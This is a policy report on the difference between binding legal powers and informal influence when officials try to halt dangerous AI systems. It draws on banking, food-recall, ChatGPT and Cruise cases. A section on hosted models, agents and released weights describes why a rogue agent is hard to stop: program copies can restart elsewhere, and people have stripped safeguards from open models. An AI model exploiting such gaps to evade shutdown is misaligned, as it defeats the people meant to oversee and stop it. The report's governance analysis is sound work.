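# Statutory Powers and Informal Authority in AI Emergencies

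## What an oversight body can order and what it can only ask

The public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) for governments have widely different powers. Some can order a company to withdraw a product and penalise it for refusing. Others test AI models, publish findings and advise ministers, but depend on companies to cooperate at almost every step. This difference may be barely noticeable in routine work, because large developers often cooperate, but in an emergency it can determine whether a dangerous system keeps running.

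Suppose a developer has released a model that officials think is dangerous, or its agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as code and web browsers, with little human involvement) is attacking outside computers, and the developer declines to stop. A regulator that can issue binding orders on its own could require a halt within the hour if it already had the evidence. Many regulators cannot act that quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to halt dangerous activities, gives an example from US workplace safety, where an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal court, which may take one or more days. A regulator that must first establish a breach of the rules may need weeks. A body with no power over the product can telephone the company in the first hour, brief other agencies during the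 first day and publish a warning within the week, but the company may lawfully ignore all of it.

Few officials have the power to halt an AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. That count makes such requirements look rarer in law than they are, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots and another twelve are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which could not give a public body a power. The seven are nearly half of the remaining fifteen, which are all national or regional instruments. But only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, concern a system in operation. The one American law among the seven, from California, deals with licensees who alter a system so that it can no longer mark its output as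 AI-made.

### Terms, and how the powers combine

A statutory power is a body's authority under legislation to require or forbid something, with legal consequences for refusal. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the US Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

Informal authority is influence based on expertise, access, reputation, persuasion or threats, without the legal power to order the act in question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, relies on this kind of influence. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, and every major US developer of frontier models (the most capable general models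 available at a given time) took part voluntarily. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that CAISI has no authority to restrict any of those models.

Moral suasion is an official's attempt to change a firm's conduct by appeal or pressure instead of a legal order. The term comes from central banking. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *What Are the Instruments of Monetary Policy?* says the central bank can persuade commercial banks because it licenses and regulates them. So suasion often relies on some other power over the same firm. Central Banking's *Stressed governments persuade banks to increase bond buying, paper finds* summarises research by Ongena, Popov and Van Horen, which found that governments used a form of moral suasion during the European sovereign debt crisis to influence how many of their bonds domestic banks held.

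An emergency order is a binding instruction that takes effect at once, before the usual full hearing or investigation. On 13 March 2019, days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred US airlines from flying the aircraft and closed US airspace to it, before anyone had established the cause. California has no comparable power over AI models, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials proposed one in November 2026.

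A repurposed power is a statutory power that officials use for something other than its original purpose. In June 2026, after informal requests failed, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic was already running as a service.

A single body may be able to order some things and only ask for others. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither law lets the recipient of the report interrupt the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework that would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release. CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators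 missed their deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

One body can also advise while another gives the orders. The Atlantic Council recommends that CAISI review models and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict them only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. CAISI would have no power to restrict a model itself, but it could block a restriction by not issuing a finding.

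### The seven steps of an intervention

An intervention has seven steps: officials learn of the danger, examine the system, decide what to do, request or order it, check compliance, lift the restriction, and account for the decision. A body that is effective at one step may have no power at the next.

A body without statutory power cannot require a developer to tell it about a danger. It relies on what the developer volunteers, on its own tests, and on users, researchers and journalists. However, the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if a disclosure can trigger enforcement, so companies might tell an evaluator that cannot punish them things they would not tell a regulator.

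Examining an AI system requires access to it, sometimes to versions without the public safeguards. A regulator with inspection powers can demand that access. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, as "not a regulator", and it depends on access that companies agree to give. If a developer refuses, such a body can still test the public version as any customer could, but only once it has been released.

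An oversight body without statutory power can reach a conclusion and announce in advance which test results would alarm it, but its conclusion has no legal effect. Legislation does not always change this. Perez finds that even AI rules that set a threshold for action often leave the company to judge whether it has crossed it. In South Korea, by contrast, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution has been built to use it.

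Statutory and informal authority differ most when officials order or ask a company to act, though how much they differ depends on the company. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that an AI company can respond to an emergency by revoking or restricting access to its model, and that companies have done so in comparatively minor incidents. If the company is willing, a request can be as quick as an order. If it is unwilling, officials without statutory power can publicise their concern, take it to an agency that has such power, or approach firms on which the developer depends, such as cloud providers. Working through other firms has a precedent. Antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't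 force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Compliance is hard to check, with or without statutory powers. A body with no right to inspect can check whether a company's public service is off, but not whether copies of the model remain or the company still uses it internally. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent, to delete those models, but the order relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had done so. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a trained model has been deleted.

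Before an oversight body lifts a restriction, it needs to test whether the danger has passed. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX set no end date. The agency lifted it 20 months later, in November 2020, once a directive had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. A developer that has paused at an oversight body's request, however, can resume whenever it likes. The body can offer to retest the model and state publicly whether the fault remains, which may influence customers and other regulators.

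Officials account for a decision by giving their reasons to a court, a legislature or the public. A court can examine an order through judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted within its legal powers and followed a lawful procedure. If a company agrees to a request, there may be nothing for a court to review and little written record. A body without statutory power is free to publish what it asked for and why, but it may have no obligation to do so. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of 13 October 2026, the US administration still had not released its framework for AI models, and it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

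### Hosted models, released weights and internal use

A legal order is effective only if someone has the technical means to carry it out. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found that in roughly 80% of them nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional. Where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the missing element was usually technical. These proportions are rough, because the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved their differences.

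What an oversight body can achieve with an order depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host can do after release: monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. An order to one company can therefore end public access everywhere. Ending access for only some users may be difficult. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone the same evening.

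Agents can be harder to stop, even when the model is hosted, because a separate program, often on another firm's server, carries out the model's instructions. Perez identifies six places where officials or companies could intervene: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. If the developer switches off the model, the program may still complete instructions it has already received. If someone shuts down the program's server, a copy of the program can start elsewhere. Neither step recalls messages or payments that have already been sent.

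*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if the private firms involved do not act voluntarily, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system fast enough, and that the realistic route is through the courts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) judges a shutdown relatively straightforward technically as long as the system is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. On-site backup power is a further obstacle because, in two recent events, it kept data centres running after they had lost their grid connection.

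Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) went to press, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from one site, and people had already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Hardware is not much of a barrier either. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, but a cluster with only a few can run it.

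An order issued after release can still stop the developer from distributing more copies and may slow the spread, but the decision that matters is made before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure, and describes staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and monitors each stage. There is limited time to settle how models should be released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, a capability that worries officials in a hosted model could appear in downloadable form within about a year.

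A company can recall a model it uses only internally, because the model sits on computers under its control, but officials may not know the model exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will go to work inside the companies that build them before anyone else can use them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that an internal model generates none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors that a public product does, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, including the ability to run code on company servers.

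Some law now covers AI systems that companies use internally. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of this use, but Kwon and Casper note that it leaves key terms undefined and provides no independent check on what the company writes. An official with full power to shut down an internal system might therefore never learn of a reason to do so.

### The questions for each case

We ask the same seven questions about each case, because cases as different as a grounded aircraft and a withdrawn chatbot can be compared only that way.

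Time to notice runs from the start of the danger until the body learns of it. Time to restriction runs from then until the product is actually off or limited. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. All three knew of the same crash, so the two-day gap between China and the FAA reflects how they decided rather than how they found out.

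Compliance covers how fully the company did what the body wanted and whether it did more than it had to. Legal basis covers which statute, if any, authorised the measure and whether legislators had such measures in mind when they wrote it.

Review concerns who could overturn the decision and whether anyone tried. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding because the injunction covered only the original order. The drillers had won in court but still could not resume work, so it matters what a review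 changed as well as whether one took place.

Publicity is how much the body disclosed about its evidence, its demands and the terms on which it relented. Side effects are the harms to people who had no part in the danger, such as customers who lose a service or firms that had built on it. These can outlast the restriction. After the drilling suspension, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although it is hard to say how much of this the blowout would have caused without the suspension.

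## Banking and food regulators with and without emergency powers

Bank and food regulators were making requests they could not enforce decades before anyone asked an AI developer to withdraw a model. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund over which it had no authority. From 2004 to 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the holding companies of large investment banks only because those companies had agreed to it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained a general power to order food recalls in 2011 but has rarely used it.

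### Why a company might do as it is asked

The best-known account, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the top of the pyramid has most of its effect without being used, because companies can see where refusal leads and settle early. They also think a regulator needs several intermediate sanctions, because companies will expect it to hesitate if its only sanction is drastic.

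In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl argue that voluntary regulation works when a government can credibly threaten to replace it with legislation if it fails. The body making the request need not be able to legislate itself. On this view CAISI, which cannot restrict any model, could still influence developers who expected Congress to act if they ignored it.

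Both theories have critics. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that climbing a pyramid step by step is unsuitable when the risk is catastrophic, because the regulator may have to start at the top. Defenders reply that starting with persuasion is only a presumption, which a regulator can set aside in a grave case. That is fair, but it assumes the regulator has the strongest powers and can use them at once. The hedge fund case illustrates Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse's point, in *Governance without a State* (2010), that private parties sometimes cooperate where no state could compel them, because they fear what will happen if they don't.

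### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between securities. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* puts its equity at about $4.8 billion at the start of 1998. On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and declared a debt moratorium, and markets around the world moved against the fund's positions at the same time. By the end of the month the fund was down 52% for the year.

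William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, later described the rescue to Congress almost hour by hour (McDonough, 1998). By his account, the fund's partners themselves told him of their difficulties in early September. On Friday 18 September he telephoned senior Wall Street officials, all of whom raised concerns about the fund unprompted. On Sunday a team led by Peter Fisher, the bank's markets head, visited the fund and learned that its positions were much larger than other market participants imagined. Early on Tuesday Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and UBS soon joined them. The firms considered taking over the fund's positions directly but judged that unworkable. They drafted terms for a joint investment instead and put them to a wider group of 13 firms that evening. On Wednesday, five days after McDonough's first calls, a separate investor group offered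 to buy the portfolio, but the offer lapsed at 12:30 p.m. After five more hours of talks, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to recapitalise the fund.

McDonough said that three of the 14 firms paid less than the other eleven and that two other firms declined, but he gave no names or sums. Press reports differed on the total. CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998) gave $3.5 billion and CBS News' *Greenspan Backs Fund Rescue* gave $3.75 billion. In the usual account, found in Roger Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed* (2000), eleven firms paid $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas paid $100 million each, for a total of $3.625 billion. Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole paid nothing.

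The firms had good reason to pay. If LTCM had defaulted, its more than 75 counterparties would have rushed to close out hundreds of billions of dollars in transactions, and McDonough thought they might have lost several billion dollars in total. In return for their money, the 14 firms also took control of the portfolio.

Self-interest alone had not produced a rescue. The fund had been looking for new capital since at least 2 September, and each creditor would have done best if the others had paid. The New York Fed brought the creditors together and explained why a disorderly collapse had to be avoided. It could not make any of them contribute, and the two firms that declined benefited from the rescue as much as those that paid.

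Defending his institution before a congressional committee, McDonough insisted that "no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone" and that the Fed had no regulatory authority over LTCM. The second statement is true, but the Fed supervised several of the banks in the room, including J.P. Morgan, and a bank may feel obliged to comply with its supervisor's request. But Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, securities firms that the Fed did not supervise, paid in full. The firms' exposure to the fund therefore probably explains their contributions better than any fear of the Fed.

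No court reviewed the rescue, because there was no order to review. Accountability came through Congress, where McDonough and Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, testified on 1 October, eight days after the agreement. In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, Greenspan (1998) presented the bank as a facilitator.

### The SEC's voluntary programme, 2004 to 2008

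*Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the SEC's limited authority over the affiliates of securities firms made it harder to identify risks like those LTCM posed. A presidential working group wanted Congress to expand that authority. In 2004 the SEC still had no statutory power to regulate the holding companies of the big investment banks, so it offered them a deal.

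According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an investment bank's broker-dealer, which the SEC already regulated, could apply for an exemption from the standard rule on how much capital it had to hold. It could then calculate its capital with its own mathematical models. In exchange, its holding company let the SEC supervise the whole group. The holding company had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, report regularly, open its books, and hold enough liquid funds to survive a year without unsecured borrowing.

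Seven firms joined the programme. The SEC directly supervised five of them, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, and left Citigroup and JP Morgan to the Federal Reserve. The firms joined partly for the easier capital rule and partly because a European Union directive would significantly restrict their European business unless they could show that a US regulator supervised the whole group. This fits Héritier and Lehmkuhl's theory well, except that the threat came from European law. That threat gave the firms a strong reason to join, but much less reason to do what the SEC's staff wanted afterwards.

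The SEC's staff seem to have hardly tested how much influence they had. They knew that Bear Stearns was exceeding its own internal limits on mortgage securities, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were understaffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgages. The inspector general found that the staff made no effort to limit the firm's concentration in mortgage securities or reduce its borrowing. An outside expert, Albert Kyle, found no sign that they had formally required or informally pressed the firm to raise more equity before March 2008. In his view, they acted as though they had no mandate to require this while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10%. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them.

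In the week of 10 March 2008, Bear Stearns' lenders stopped renewing its loans, even those backed by good collateral. The New York Fed provided emergency funding through JP Morgan on Friday, and by Sunday JP Morgan had agreed to buy the firm. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital requirements throughout.

On 26 September Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said that "voluntary regulation does not work". In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he argued that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the start, and attributed the inspector general's main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority. By then the SEC had almost no firms left to supervise directly under the programme. Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming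 bank holding companies under the Fed.

The evidence only partly supports Cox. A supervisor will find it hard to press a firm that can withdraw from supervision. But the SEC could have revoked a firm's exemption, and the inspector general criticised staff for failing to ask firms to act as well as for failing to order them to. Bear Stearns met the 10% standard, so a statutory programme with the same standard would have given staff nothing to enforce against it. Mandatory supervision did not always prevent failure either. On 25 September, the day before Cox's statement, the Office of Thrift Supervision closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank over which it had full statutory authority.

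The inspector general did not claim that poor oversight caused Bear Stearns' collapse. The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit flawed and inaccurate, although it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

### Food recalls before and after 2011

Before 2011, if a food company refused to recall a contaminated product, the FDA generally had to go to court. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on 4 January 2011, let the agency itself order a recall of any food except infant formula, which an earlier law already covered.

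The statute works like a short enforcement pyramid. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal year 2024 sets out the steps:

1. The FDA finds a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated or carries an unlawful label, and that it will cause serious harm or death.
2. It formally offers the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the food voluntarily, by a deadline.
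3. If the company does not, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to notify others in the supply chain.
4. The company can request an informal hearing, which takes place within two days of the order.
5. The FDA then orders a recall with a timetable and progress reports, or modifies or withdraws the original order.

So the company must stop selling before it gets a hearing, but it does not have to retrieve what it has already sold until afterward. This lets officials act quickly while giving the company a prompt chance to show that they are wrong.

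The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order on 2 April 2018, more than seven years after it gained the power to do so. The order was against Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company that sold powdered kratom, a plant product that US law treats as a food when sold as a supplement. Several of the company's products had tested positive for salmonella. According to FDA (2018), the company had failed to cooperate with requests for a voluntary recall.

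How often the FDA has used the power depends on what counts as a use. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026) counts one, the kratom order. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counts three. Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date*, written before the kratom order, counts a 2013 recall of pet treats by Kasel Associates Industries. The Food Safety News counts probably include cases in which the FDA made the formal offer in step 2 but did not issue an order.

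Those intermediate cases are the best evidence for the pyramid. HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018) reports that the supplement seller USP Labs and a pet food firm at first declined to recall their products, then did so without an order. The prospect of an order may well have changed their minds. But two companies are a small sample, and bad publicity or pressure from shops could have had the same effect.

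A case from 2026 fits the theory less well. Investigators linked an outbreak of E. coli, mostly among young children, to raw cheddar from Raw Farm, a large California dairy. The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026) records that by 15 March the company had declined to withdraw its cheese, and that by 30 March the agency had asked again and received no reply. The FDA never ordered a recall, but Raw Farm recalled the cheese on 2 April, at least 18 days after its first refusal. The company said it was acting "under protest", but retracted those words five days later.

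*Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the agency gave no reason. Members of Congress asked whether the health secretary's relationship with the company had played a part. A more ordinary possibility is that officials doubted an order would survive a challenge, because the FDA had interviews with patients but no contaminated cheese from the relevant period, and Raw Farm cited 14,000 negative tests of its own. No one can show that the delay made people ill, because the last known illness began on 20 February, before the FDA's first public notice.

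In October 2026, after Raw Farm's refusal, the FDA published warnings about two other products whose makers would not recall them. One was smoked fish that the company had produced without controls against botulism (Food Safety News, *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk*, 2026). The other was a cat food that had tested positive for salmonella (Food Safety News, *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food*, 2026). A public warning makes refusing more damaging to the company without requiring the agency to defend an order.

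Recall data cannot establish that the FDA rarely needs to order food recalls because companies know it can. Most companies also recalled food voluntarily before 2011, when the FDA could only go to court. A power can go unused because companies fear it, because they would have complied anyway, or because the agency is reluctant to use it. It would be useful to compare how often companies refused a first request before and after 2011, and how long they took to comply.

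The FDA's annual reports to Congress count companies that received a formal offer under step 2, not those that refused an informal request. They include public warnings only if the agency issued them after such an offer. If the FDA never sent one to Raw Farm, that company's refusal, the most prominent in years, would not appear in the figures. Even a completed recall does not prove that the food is gone, since FDA officials have found shops still stocking recalled products.

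### A simple model of compliance

A small model helps to separate the reasons for complying. Suppose that officials ask a company to withdraw a product. Let C be the cost of complying, R the cost to its reputation of refusing, p the probability that an order follows a refusal, and L the added loss that an order would bring. A company that cares only about cost complies when

C < R + p × L

With illustrative values of C = 40, R = 10 and L = 100, the company complies only if p is above 30%. At 20%, it would lose an expected 10 + 20 = 30 by refusing and 40 by complying, so it refuses. At 40%, its expected loss from refusing rises to 50, so it complies. If the officials have no power to issue an order and nobody else is likely to step in, p is close to zero, and the company complies only if C is less than R.

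The table shows how the threshold moves when the circumstances change.

| Situation | C | R | L | Company complies if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 10 | 100 | 30% |
| An order would come too late to cause half the loss | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| Officials publish a warning, so refusal looks worse | 40 | 25 | 100 | 15% |
| Rivals release competing products during the pause | 90 | 10 | 100 | 80% |
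| Rivals pause too | 20 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

Urgency can weaken a request even when an order is certain to come eventually. If a company expects to earn most of its profit in the first two weeks, an order in the third week is not much of a threat. Urgency also limits how long officials can reasonably wait for an answer. Suppose an immediate order would do 50 units of harm through litigation and lost goodwill, and a request has an 80% chance of avoiding that harm. Asking first then avoids 40 units on average. If the product does 5 units of harm a day, waiting is worthwhile for up to eight days, but at 50 units a day it is worthwhile for less than one day.

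In a release race, each company's answer depends on what it expects the others to do. Take two rivals with the costs in the last two rows, and let p be 50%, so that refusing costs each of them 10 + 50 = 60. If one expects the other to pause, it will pause too, because that costs only 20. If it expects the other to release, it will also release, because pausing would cost 90. Both outcomes are stable. Officials may be able to move the companies from releasing to pausing by getting them to commit together, without changing the threat. The New York Fed did something similar when it put LTCM's creditors in one room.

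Explaining that rescue requires another term in the model, because LTCM's creditors expected to lose money themselves if the fund collapsed. This private loss, D, adds to the right-hand side. If D is 35, the company in the starting case complies even when p is zero, since 10 + 35 is more than 40.

R can also be negative, because a company whose customers distrust the authorities may gain from defying them. This may explain Raw Farm's behaviour. If R were −10, the threshold in the starting case would rise from 30% to 50%.

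### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The LTCM rescue is the hardest of these cases to apply to AI, because the firms that paid were protecting their own money. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. The developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but its own loss is probably much smaller than that of a bank owed money by a failing fund. An AI developer also has rivals who gain if it pauses, whereas LTCM's creditors all stood to lose from the same collapse.

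Unlike AI officials, food regulators can test a sample for a known pathogen and apply a legal standard that predates the dispute. Even so, Raw Farm contested the evidence for weeks. Officials who want a model withdrawn may have to argue about what counts as dangerous as well as whether the model qualifies. A food recall can also retrieve at least some of the product, while nobody can retrieve every copy of a model's weights.

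The SEC programme is a closer parallel to today's voluntary testing of AI models, since the firms agreed to let officials inspect them. It suggests that access is of limited use if officials do not press the company on what they find. The SEC's staff had a numerical standard, regular financial reports and direct contact with the firms, but still did not ask Bear Stearns to raise more capital.

No one can yet put reliable numbers into the model for AI either. The FDA deals with thousands of food companies, most of which comply, so a refusal stands out. There are only a few frontier developers, and p depends on what their managers believe officials will do. Those beliefs can be wrong, particularly if the order relies on a repurposed power, as it did after informal requests to Anthropic failed in June 2026. Officials can try to raise p with threats, but in the United States a threat used to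 suppress speech may be unlawful coercion.

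## Regulators that restricted ChatGPT, Cruise and Grok

Regulators in Italy, California and the United Kingdom have acted against AI products under laws that were not written for frontier models. In 2023, Italy used data protection law against OpenAI's ChatGPT, and California used its rules on driverless cars against the robotaxi company Cruise. In January 2026, the UK opened a case under its law on online platforms after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The Italian and Californian regulators could halt a product immediately and deal with any dispute afterwards, whereas the British regulator first had to gather evidence and hear from the company.

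### ChatGPT in Italy, spring 2023

ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023, less than four months after its public release. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the breach from the press. On 30 March, the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as the legal basis. This article lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. An internal rule allowed the Garante's president to act alone in urgent cases, and its board ratified the order on 8 April.

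The breach prompted the order, but the authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age filter, although OpenAI intended the service for users over 13.

Italy's order formally banned data processing, not the chatbot itself, but OpenAI could hardly answer Italian users without processing what they typed. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and told the authority it was willing to cooperate.

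On 11 April the Garante set out its terms, and in a press notice, *ChatGPT*, it promised to suspend the ban if OpenAI met them by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to the use of that data in training, give them a way to have false information corrected or erased, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

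ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had made its privacy policy and its opt-out form for users' content easier to find, and had added a form that let people across the EU refuse to have their data used in training. The order applied only in Italy, but it also changed the service in other countries.

Italy's data protection authority then spent another 18 months on the underlying case. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It alleged, among other breaches, that OpenAI had never properly carried out the information campaign the authority had required in April 2023. If that is right, OpenAI regained its Italian users without meeting all the authority's terms.

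In March 2026 Rome's court of first instance annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main or only EU office in one country answers to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no recognised EU office when the Garante banned ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

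The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed, ruling that the case belonged to whoever had jurisdiction at the time of the final decision, which by November 2024 was Ireland. It found that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully but should have handed them over.

PPC Land reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It also did not rule on the 2023 emergency order, which OpenAI had not asked it to annul. The judgment limits what the Garante can now do to OpenAI, but the GDPR still lets a national authority take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months in exceptional circumstances.

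The Garante used the power again in early 2025, when it restricted how the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek could process Italian users' data, after millions of people had downloaded the app within days (Garante, 2026).

### Cruise in California, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

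Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The California DMV (2023) said that the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from the company mentioned the dragging, and that the department learned of it only from another government agency.

Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another state regulator. The investigators concluded that staff had played the full 45-second video or tried to, but that a poor internet connection may have frozen or blanked out the crucial part. They could not determine from computer records which version Cruise had shown, and they did not interview the regulators, so their conclusion relies mainly on Cruise's account.

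The two sides agree on the more important point, that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the meetings with officials. They had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. One employee told the investigators that a colleague had left the DMV meeting relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging.

That afternoon Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, without technical trouble. The officials noticed the second movement immediately and had the video replayed up to half a dozen times. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also received a copy on 3 October. These four agencies had the evidence within a day of the crash, but the agency that could suspend the permits did not.

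The DMV asked for the full footage on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a different video that lacked the camera angles showing the impact most clearly. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a tense meeting on 16 October, the officials accused the company of having misled them.

On the morning of 24 October, Cruise's chief executive called the DMV's director to plead for another solution, and his staff asked for one more day. The suspension order arrived at 10:28 a.m. KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that Cruise would stop all its driverless operations in San Francisco.

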